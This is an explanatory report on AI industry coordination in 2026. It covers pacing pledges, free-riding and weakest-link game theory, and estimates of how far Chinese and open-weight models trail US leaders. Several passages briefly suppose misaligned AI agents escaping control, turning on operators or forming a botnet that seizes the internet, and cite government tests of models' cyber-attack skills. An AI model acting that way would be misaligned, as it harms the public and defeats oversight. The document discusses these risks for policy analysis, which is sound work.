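# Non-participating developers and free-riding as limits on industry coordination in AI

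## Coalitions, outsiders and free-riding: the basic terms

Industry coordination in AI means agreement among frontier developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far) about how carefully or quickly they work, or what they release. In September 2026, the heads of four of these companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) endorsed a slower pace of development. As of early December, no law required any of the four to slow down.

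On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, a policy known as pacing. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), leaders of three other AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

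Employees acted first. In July, 1,134 staff of the leading companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing, though Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) noted that they were not asking to slow anything yet. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out a starting point for shared safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress by 4 December,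 none of which had passed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

The developers that have joined a given agreement form a coalition, and an outsider is any developer that the agreement does not bind. Outsiders create two problems for coordination. First, an outsider can cause harm itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's argument that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. Second, restraint can put members at too great a disadvantage against outsiders. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, raised this objection on the day of the endorsements, arguing that slowing down just lets adversaries catch up.

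### What developers can agree on

How much an outsider can undermine an agreement depends on what the agreement covers. Some agreements concern safety practices, such as how a company tests its models, who may inspect them, and how it guards their weights (the numbers that are set in training and make up the finished model). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. He compared this arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Acting alone made sense because an outsider cannot undo most of the good that a safety practice does. If the evaluators catch a dangerous flaw in an Anthropic model, finding it is still useful even if a rival admits no evaluators. However, the public remains exposed to the rival's models, and the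 careful firm bears a burden that the rival avoids.

Limits on deployment are more fragile. A developer following such a limit withholds a finished model or opens it only to chosen users, usually because the model could help someone attack computer systems or build a weapon. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Such a limit protects people only while nobody else offers the same capability, because an attacker needs only one source. If an outsider offers it in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, the outsider cannot recall the model and users can train its safeguards away.

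Agreements on pace are the most exposed to free-riding. Amodei uses pacing to mean that companies take adequate time to make a model safe and that third parties confirm it, not that training halts. In practice, a limit on pace could cap either capabilities or the inputs used to produce them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that Hashim and colleagues describe, would allow a regulator to require both. Either way, the coalition gains time, and an outsider can use the same time to catch up.

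Lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* separates two versions. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about money, talent and chips. But a coalition considering a full stop needs the forward-looking gap, which estimates how long outsiders would take to catch up with a leader who stands still. Catching up would take longer if the leader only slowed down. Amodei writes that if US companies slowed by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

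### Who stays outside, and why

Fast followers reach the leaders' level of capability some months after the leaders did, usually at lower cost. One reason for the lower cost is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower learn from a leader's product without repeating all of the leader's research. Often nobody has asked these firms to join an agreement. The leaders negotiate with one another, and Amodei's proposals for legislation would exempt smaller companies. That exemption is reasonable while the followers are far behind, but if they catch up, it would exempt developers as capable as the leaders.

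Developers that publish their model weights stay out of coalitions for another reason. They might willingly accept rules on testing, but an agreement to restrict who can use a model conflicts with publishing its weights, because the developer cannot cut off users once the weights are public. Such a developer may therefore belong to a coalition on safety practices and be an outsider to one on deployment, so it makes little sense to call a company an outsider without naming the agreement.

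Foreign laboratories answer to other governments, and in the American debate the phrase mostly means Chinese ones. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having the same second thoughts. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, and his plan leaves China to talks between governments rather than inviting Chinese firms into the industry coalition. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to join would have no obvious way to do so.

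New entrants are developers that did not exist, or did not build frontier models, when the others made their agreement. A pact signed by every leading laboratory in 2020 would have missed Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI, which Musk started in 2023. Two of the four companies in September's endorsements would not have been bound by it. The main barrier to entry is compute, the chips and electricity needed to train and run a model, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient for frontier models. But money can buy compute, and a developer that cannot buy the chips can sometimes rent them. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that were renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

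A holdout is an outsider that declined an invitation to join. Musk came close to being one. According to Berkowitz, he had pointedly stayed out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown until 12 September. His reversal shows that a refusal can be temporary, and presumably an endorsement can be too.

These descriptions overlap. A Chinese company that publishes its weights and trails the leaders by some months fits three of them. The reason a developer is outside the coalition still matters, because it determines what might bring that developer in. A holdout has considered the offer and rejected it, so the coalition needs a better offer or some form of compulsion. A follower that nobody asked may need only an invitation. A company that does not exist yet cannot negotiate, so only a rule that applies to new developers can cover it.

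### Free-riding between two firms

In economics, a public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and one person's enjoyment does not use it up. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe fits the definition well. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If restraint by some companies prevents that, companies that showed none keep their networks too. Companies free-ride when they benefit from others' restraint without giving anything up themselves.

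An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. A developer that holds back loses 4 through idle computers and late products. It also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 3 to each developer, whichever one held back. A developer that races avoids this loss but makes nobody safer.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
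| A holds back | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both hold back, each gains 3 twice and loses 4, which leaves 2. If only B holds back, A gets 3 by racing, compared with 2 if it also held back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. A therefore does better to race whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and end with 0 although each could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither firm is reckless or doubts the danger. Each firm values safety at 3 per restrained firm, but it bears the whole loss from its own restraint and receives only half of the benefit.

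*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush out AI systems for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest score, and a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. With practical safeguards in place, they put only five risks above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not among them. These figures are beliefs rather than measured frequencies, but they suggest that the panel thinks policy can reduce racing.

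The table may overstate what a firm loses by holding back. Amodei has long argued that safety brings a firm benefits that offset some of the loss, through what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, a firm gains 3 from its own restraint and loses 4, so if the recruits, customers and good publicity it attracts are worth more than 1, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears.

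It is hard to tell whether they are worth that much. Amodei has a stake in the question, and he concedes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors, according to Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning its training delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

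### A third firm that never agreed

Suppose that A and B see the problem and sign an agreement to hold back. Either can still cheat by racing in secret, which gets it 3 instead of 2. A fine above 1 removes that gain if the other firm is certain to find out, but if it finds out only half the time, the fine has to exceed 2. The main difficulty with members is therefore detecting cheating. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the new one, so nobody can audit the pause. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, whom he calls the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable.

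The example now includes a third developer, C, which never signed. When any firm holds back, it gives up 4, as before, and all three firms gain 3 each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B hold back, C races | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All three hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B hold back, C races and takes their customers | −1 | −1 | 12 |

C gets 6 by staying out and would get 5 by joining. It has broken no promise, so it can race openly without being fined. Better monitoring, which helps against members who cheat, would therefore not change C's choice. The members can change C's payoffs in two other ways. They can offer a club benefit, an advantage reserved for those who join, which in this example must be worth more than 1 to C. Or they can seek state backing, the use of law to apply the rule to firms that never accepted it, with a fine of more than 1.

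In the second row, A and B still gain from their agreement even though C free-rides. They get 2 each, compared with 0 if everyone raced. The last row adds competition for customers. C ships sooner and wins business worth 3 from each of them, which takes A and B down to −1. They would now do better to abandon the agreement and race, though neither has cheated. They would break even if they lost 2 each. C's payoff from staying out has grown from 6 to 12, so a club benefit or a fine would have to exceed 7 to make joining worthwhile for C. If C spends its gains on a faster programme, the coalition's restraint has increased risky activity outside the coalition, an effect called leakage.

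The 3s are the most doubtful numbers here because they rest on the assumption that each firm's restraint removes its own share of the danger, whatever the others do. If one careless laboratory is enough to cause the disaster, A and B each give up 4 and get little or nothing in return while C races.

A and B could also promise to hold back only if C does. C then has to choose between 5 and 0, and it should join. But A and B would each lose 2 by carrying out the threat (in the version without lost customers), so C may not believe them. The condition is also very likely to fail when there are many rivals. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge applied only if every competitor did the same, and dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The delay that Anthropic announced in November has no such condition. In terms of the first table,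 the company has chosen to hold back for at least six weeks whatever the other firm does.

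## When the least careful developer sets the risk

Some kinds of safety increase with each contribution, as in the example with firms A, B and C, but others depend on whichever developer takes the least care.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n people, and X is the protection that all of them enjoy, the three rules are:

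- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest effort
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest effort

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island that Brooks describes in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so nobody gets more protection than that dyke provides. The best-shot rule applies where one success is enough for everyone. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth, which a single country could deflect. Climate change follows the sum rule because it depends on all countries' total emissions.

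In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods in the same way. Disease eradication is the standard weakest-link case, because one country that lets a disease circulate can reinfect the rest. Smallpox was killing more than a million people a year when the world set out to eradicate it. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. According to Resources, the disease would still exist if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people nearby.

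Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a weakest-link good less than a good that follows the sum rule, and undersupply a best-shot good more. Free-riding on a weakest link is less attractive because anyone who slackens lowers their own protection along with everybody else's. Brooks reproduces a two-player version in which each player receives 2 only if both contribute, and contributing subtracts 1 from a player's payoff. If the partner contributes, a player gets 1 by contributing and 0 by shirking. If the partner shirks, contributing yields −1 and shirking yields 0. Each player therefore does best by matching the partner, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it was best to race whatever the other firm did. Two developers in the matching game would need only to trust each other.

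*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, examines weakest-link systems, where reliability depends on the least careful player. It shows that when players want different amounts of protection, the one with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level for everyone, and the others have no reason to do more. It also finds that when costs vary, these systems become less reliable as the group grows, because a larger group probably includes somebody for whom care is very expensive. If AI safety strictly followed the weakest-link rule, a new entrant could never raise the standard, and a careful developer that knew of a careless one would be wasting money on precautions beyond the careless one's level.

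According to Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, theory predicts that countries would not free-ride on smallpox eradication, but some could not eliminate the disease without help. Raising the money proved hard even though the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1, and the effort very nearly failed. Donors contributed $98 million and the countries where smallpox was endemic contributed $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The lesson for AI applies only to developers that want to be careful but lack the means. They might accept free safety tools or security staff, but a developer that sees no danger has no use for them.

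### Five developers and one outsider

Arguments about AI usually concern the chance of a disaster rather than an amount of effort. Suppose that any one developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, that developer i has a chance pᵢ of doing so over some period, and that the developers' accidents are independent, so that one has no bearing on another. Developer i avoids disaster with probability 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance that nobody causes a disaster, and therefore:

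total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

In a hypothetical example, five developers each have an independent 5% risk of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the total risk is 22.6%. If four of them form a coalition and cut their risks to 1% while the outsider stays at 5%, the total falls to 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.95), or 8.7%. Under the pure weakest-link rule, the total is the risk of the most dangerous developer, so it stays at 5%.

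| | Independent risks | Pure weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 5% | 22.6% | 5% |
| Four at 1%, outsider at 5% | 8.7% | 5% |
| All five at 1% | 4.9% | 1% |

With independent risks, the coalition removes about three-fifths of the total risk without the outsider. If the outsider joined, the total would fall by another 3.8 percentage points. The outsider is the largest remaining source of risk, and the members cannot bring the total below 5% however careful they become. The outsider would have to raise its own risk to about 19% to cancel the coalition's reduction, which is conceivable if it sped up in response. In the right-hand column, the four firms' restraint does not reduce the total risk.

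Both columns describe a world in which one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but AI safety is a weakest-link problem only if the developers' failures would also coincide. The right-hand column fits a world where the members' systems would go wrong only when the outsider's would too, perhaps because everyone relies on one training method with a hidden flaw. A member that protects itself from the flaw then gains nothing, because the outsider causes the catastrophe anyway.

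If the failures never coincided, the risks would add up to 25% before the coalition acts and 9% afterwards. The four firms' restraint therefore lowers the total risk by anywhere from zero to 16 percentage points, depending on the overlap. Real developers' failures would probably overlap partly, since the developers use similar methods and hire from one another, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

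### Which rule fits which AI risk

| Risk or protection | Closest rule | Effect of one careless but capable developer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a freely available model | Weakest link | Attackers use its model |
| Theft of weights | Weakest link, among models worth stealing | Thieves target it |
| Loss of control of a system | Independent risks | It adds its own chance of disaster |
| Safety research that all can use | Best shot | Little, if others do the research |
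| Defence against other people's AI | Mixed | Others must spend more to protect themselves |

Misuse is the clearest weakest-link risk, because an attacker will pick a capable model without safeguards if one exists. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, imagine a research team that publishes a model with biological skills because it expects the model to speed up medicine and save lives. If the team is wrong about the danger, its decision puts everyone at risk, even if most other groups would have kept the model private. The coalition's restraint still delays misuse until an outsider's model is capable enough.

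Thieves can also choose which developer to target, and they can use a stolen model without its owner's safeguards. But a thief who wants the best model gains little from stealing one that is a year behind, so the weakest link is the least secure developer among those whose models are worth stealing. That developer could easily be a coalition member if the agreement doesn't cover security. Unlike a company that chooses to publish its weights, one that is robbed of them loses an expensive asset, so even a developer outside the coalition might accept help with security.

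Loss of control fits the independent-risk formula better. Each developer that trains and runs highly capable systems runs its own risk that one will escape or turn on its operators. Amodei's botnet would need only one developer's agents to get loose, but every developer that keeps control of its agents removes one way for the botnet to start. This classification is weaker if developers' failures overlap. If loss of control came almost entirely from a flaw common to all current methods, the risk would move towards the weakest-link column.

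A single probability for "AI risk" is hard to use for judging how much developers outside a coalition matter. Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities within five years if nobody adds safeguards. That category covers deliberate misuse, misaligned systems and accidents, so the figure combines a risk that one outsider can sustain alone with risks that a coalition could reduce without that outsider's cooperation.

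Safety research comes closest to best shot. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, every other laboratory can use it. An outsider that does no safety research therefore does little damage by free-riding, and the coalition should want it to copy the results. The drawback, which Hirshleifer identified, is that everyone may wait for someone else to do the work. The benefit also depends on each developer using the research, since a test that delays a launch by a month protects people only from the developers that run it.

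Cyber defence combines the best-shot and weakest-link rules. One defender who finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software has done it for everyone, as in best shot. But each organisation has to install the fix itself, and an attacker may need only one unprotected machine to get into its network, as in weakest link. Many cases fall between the pure rules, and Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* gives a formula for the range between sum and weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Weights of 1 for every contribution give the sum, and a weight of 1 for the smallest and 0 for the rest gives the weakest link. If the weights decline gradually, the least careful party matters most but the others still count.

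### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful developer with good intentions can make a harmful release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can act alone and every member cares only about the common good. Such groups still act too often, because the member who most overestimates the benefit goes ahead. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm.

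In their model, a release has a true value to society, V\*, and each of N developers estimates it with a random error. A developer releases if its estimate is above zero. If the release is in fact harmful, each developer has some probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for independent accident risks.

Suppose V\* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then releases the harmful model 16% of the time. The chance of a release rises to 29% with two developers, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though each developer is still right 84% of the time. This calculation assumes independent errors, but developers that study the same test results would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase is probably smaller. Developers also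 profit from releases, however, which tempts them to act on estimates that a disinterested judge would reject.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can pool their evidence, take a majority vote, or each demand a higher estimate before acting. If initiatives are as likely to be bad as good, and the developers' errors are as large as the typical differences between initiatives, four developers do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1, rather than above 0. By the same formula, this higher bar lowers the chance of the harmful release from 50% to about 9%. If three developers adopt it and the fourth does not, the chance is about 21%. As with accidents, the three developers remove much of the risk, and most of what remains comes from the fourth.

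In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming. The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse, when any one party can block something good. For example, if an AI agreement takes effect only once every developer signs, the developer with the lowest opinion of it can block it.

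However, many people in history were right to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle would not clearly have made the past better, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on that concession. In defence of the principle, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressures to conform may have offset the curse in earlier societies. For AI, the case for caution is strongest when a developer is about to publish weights, because the developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a release.

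### When a careless outsider is harmless

The weakest-link claim holds only if an outsider can do the full damage. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate significantly. A start-up training small models is in a similar position, however poor its safety practices. If the outsider in the five-developer example had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe rather than 5%, the coalition's restraint would bring the total risk down to 4%, which is lower than if all five were equally capable and careful. A developer with few chips can also run fewer copies of a rogue agent than a leading developer could.

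But capability grows, and whether an outsider stays harmless depends on the kind of harm. Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen can still do so however far ahead the leaders move. The danger of cyberattacks depends more on how attackers' capabilities compare with defenders'. A model that could have broken into most networks one year may achieve little the next if defenders have used better models to find and fix the flaws.

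Brooks makes the same point about the dykes on Anarchia. An islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, although the usual story assumes that each islander builds only along the coast. Brooks divides a square island between two people, A and B. A's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and enclosing A's land takes a dyke as long as three. B's neglect makes protection 50% more expensive for A, but it does not flood A's land. B even benefits, because the dyke that A builds across the middle protects B on that side.

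Leading developers can do something similar by giving defenders their best models before outsiders have anything as good. Whether that makes up for an outsider's carelessness depends on what effort costs each side relative to its stakes. In a model of an attacker and a defender, Varian assumes that the chance of a successful attack depends on the difference between their efforts. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what it could lose, than it costs the attacker, relative to what it could gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker still keeps attacking. Better AI lowers the cost of effort for both sides, so a leader's model helps only if it lowers defenders' costs more than the outsider's model lowers attackers' costs.

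Defending against misuse of an outsider's models seems achievable in software, where a fix is very easy to copy, although many organisations are slow to install it. Defence looks much harder in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage there because a pathogen can spread around the world before anyone mounts an effective defence. Within 100 days of its detection, the omicron variant of the coronavirus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe, even though governments had already spent two years fighting the disease. Even a coalition with the best models would struggle to protect people from an engineered virus that spread as fast and killed more of those it infected. In biology, the coalition's main protection against a careless outsider is that the outsider's models are not yet good enough to help an attacker, and that protection lasts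 only until the outsider catches up.

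## How far followers trail the leading developers

Estimates from 2026 of how far the best Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones range from two to nine months. Much of that spread comes from differences in estimation method.

### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To measure a follower's lag, an analyst finds the date when a leading model first exceeded the follower's score and counts the months since then.

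For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had by then reached 157.7, about 6 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to nearly 8 points, although the time lag had grown by only three days.

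A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and then grows by a day every day until its next release, so measuring on release day understates the typical lag. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched on one index a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model was 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the same index. Epoch instead averages the lag over every day in a period.

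### Why points and months can disagree

News reports often give the gap as a difference in scores, which can shrink while the lag in time grows. Suppose a leader scores 40 in January, 70 in July, 80 the next January and 85 the next July, with steady progress in between. A follower that scores 55 in the first July is 15 points behind. It is three months behind, because the leader passed 55 in April. If the follower scores 75 in the second July, it is 10 points behind, but the leader passed 75 in October, so the lag is now nine months.

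Averaging in many easy tests makes a follower look close to the leaders, because scores bunch together as the leaders approach the top of a test. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a harder test that involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

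ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that put the gap at 6%, down from 9% a month earlier and 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many benchmarks, and the best American model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That is a gap of 28%. New releases explain part of the jump, but the percentage gap on one index is almost no guide to the gap on another.

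A follower's lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap is six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. If the leaders speed up, a follower can therefore fall further behind in points while its lag in months gets shorter.

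### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best models by three months on average, or about 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

Epoch uses a lenient test for whether a follower has caught up. It recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counts a follower as level with an earlier leader if the follower comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag would be six months instead of four. Dividing the 8-point gap by a rate of 14 points a year gives nearly seven months. Six or seven months is probably closer to what most people mean by "behind".

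For Chinese models, Epoch AI used a stricter rule that counts two models as level only if their scores are within a point of each other. Between 2023 and late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so they are unlikely to really be four months further behind than open-weight models in general. The stricter rule probably explains most of the difference, though the three-month average also includes American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama series.

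The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a capable open-weight reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's first, although it did not fully catch up. The long lags of 2023 and early 2024 are a poor guide to how much time a coalition would have now.

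### Government tests and cyber skills

Government institutes run many of these tests themselves, and some of their tests are secret. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Its method comes from school testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model succeeds with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, gives equal weight to five subject areas, and converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

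GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did better. CAISI judged it similar overall to a model from December 2025, about six months earlier, and similar in cyber skills to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached almost the same result on cyber in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

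AISI warned that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the next major Chinese model, had not matched them by late July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When the institutes asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome, the best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind in October. Epoch uses different tests from AISI, so this doesn't establish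 that the gap grew over the summer.

### Estimates from the end of 2026

Tom's Hardware forecast on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The article started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and reached nine by assuming that American companies would succeed in curbing distillation. Reuters' reporting in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times, gives the forecast some support. Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship model, and Moonshot expected that losing its overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. But the reporting relied on unnamed sources, and a late model could still be strong.

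The December estimates are lower. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put them six to seven months behind. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, even while commentators described China as catching up. A current lag of six or seven months fits the evidence better than three or nine.

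### Gaps among the leading American firms

The leading American firms are much closer together. On 5 February, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3 and 155.9 in Epoch's May 2026 data, and Google released one that scored 156.6 two weeks later. OpenAI retook the lead on 5 March. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored 155.1, a level Anthropic and OpenAI had passed about two months earlier. Anthropic's next flagship was also about two months behind when it came out. These lags are rough, because the uncertainty range around each score is several times wider than the differences between the firms' scores.

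A firm that delayed for six weeks, as Anthropic did, could therefore lose its place among its American rivals. Even if each week of delay set the firm back a full week, the delay would use up only about a fifth of the American lead over China.

### Converting months into capability

One measure of a model's capability is the length of the longest task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every d months, a follower L months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d). Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, so a seven-month lag is a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. When the leader can complete a 20-hour task, the follower is limited to tasks of about six hours.

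| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |

A lag that stays the same in months becomes a wider gap in capability when progress speeds up. Whether a factor of 3.4 keeps anyone safe depends on the danger. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The best American models succeed more often, but that does little to protect those companies.

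### Sources of error

Analysts usually measure the lag from the date the leading model became public, but its developer may have had it for months by then. If a Chinese model matched Anthropic's Mythos in December, the lag would be six months measured from Mythos's release in June and ten months measured from February, when Anthropic already had it. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public results, so its figures may understate the lead American companies have internally.

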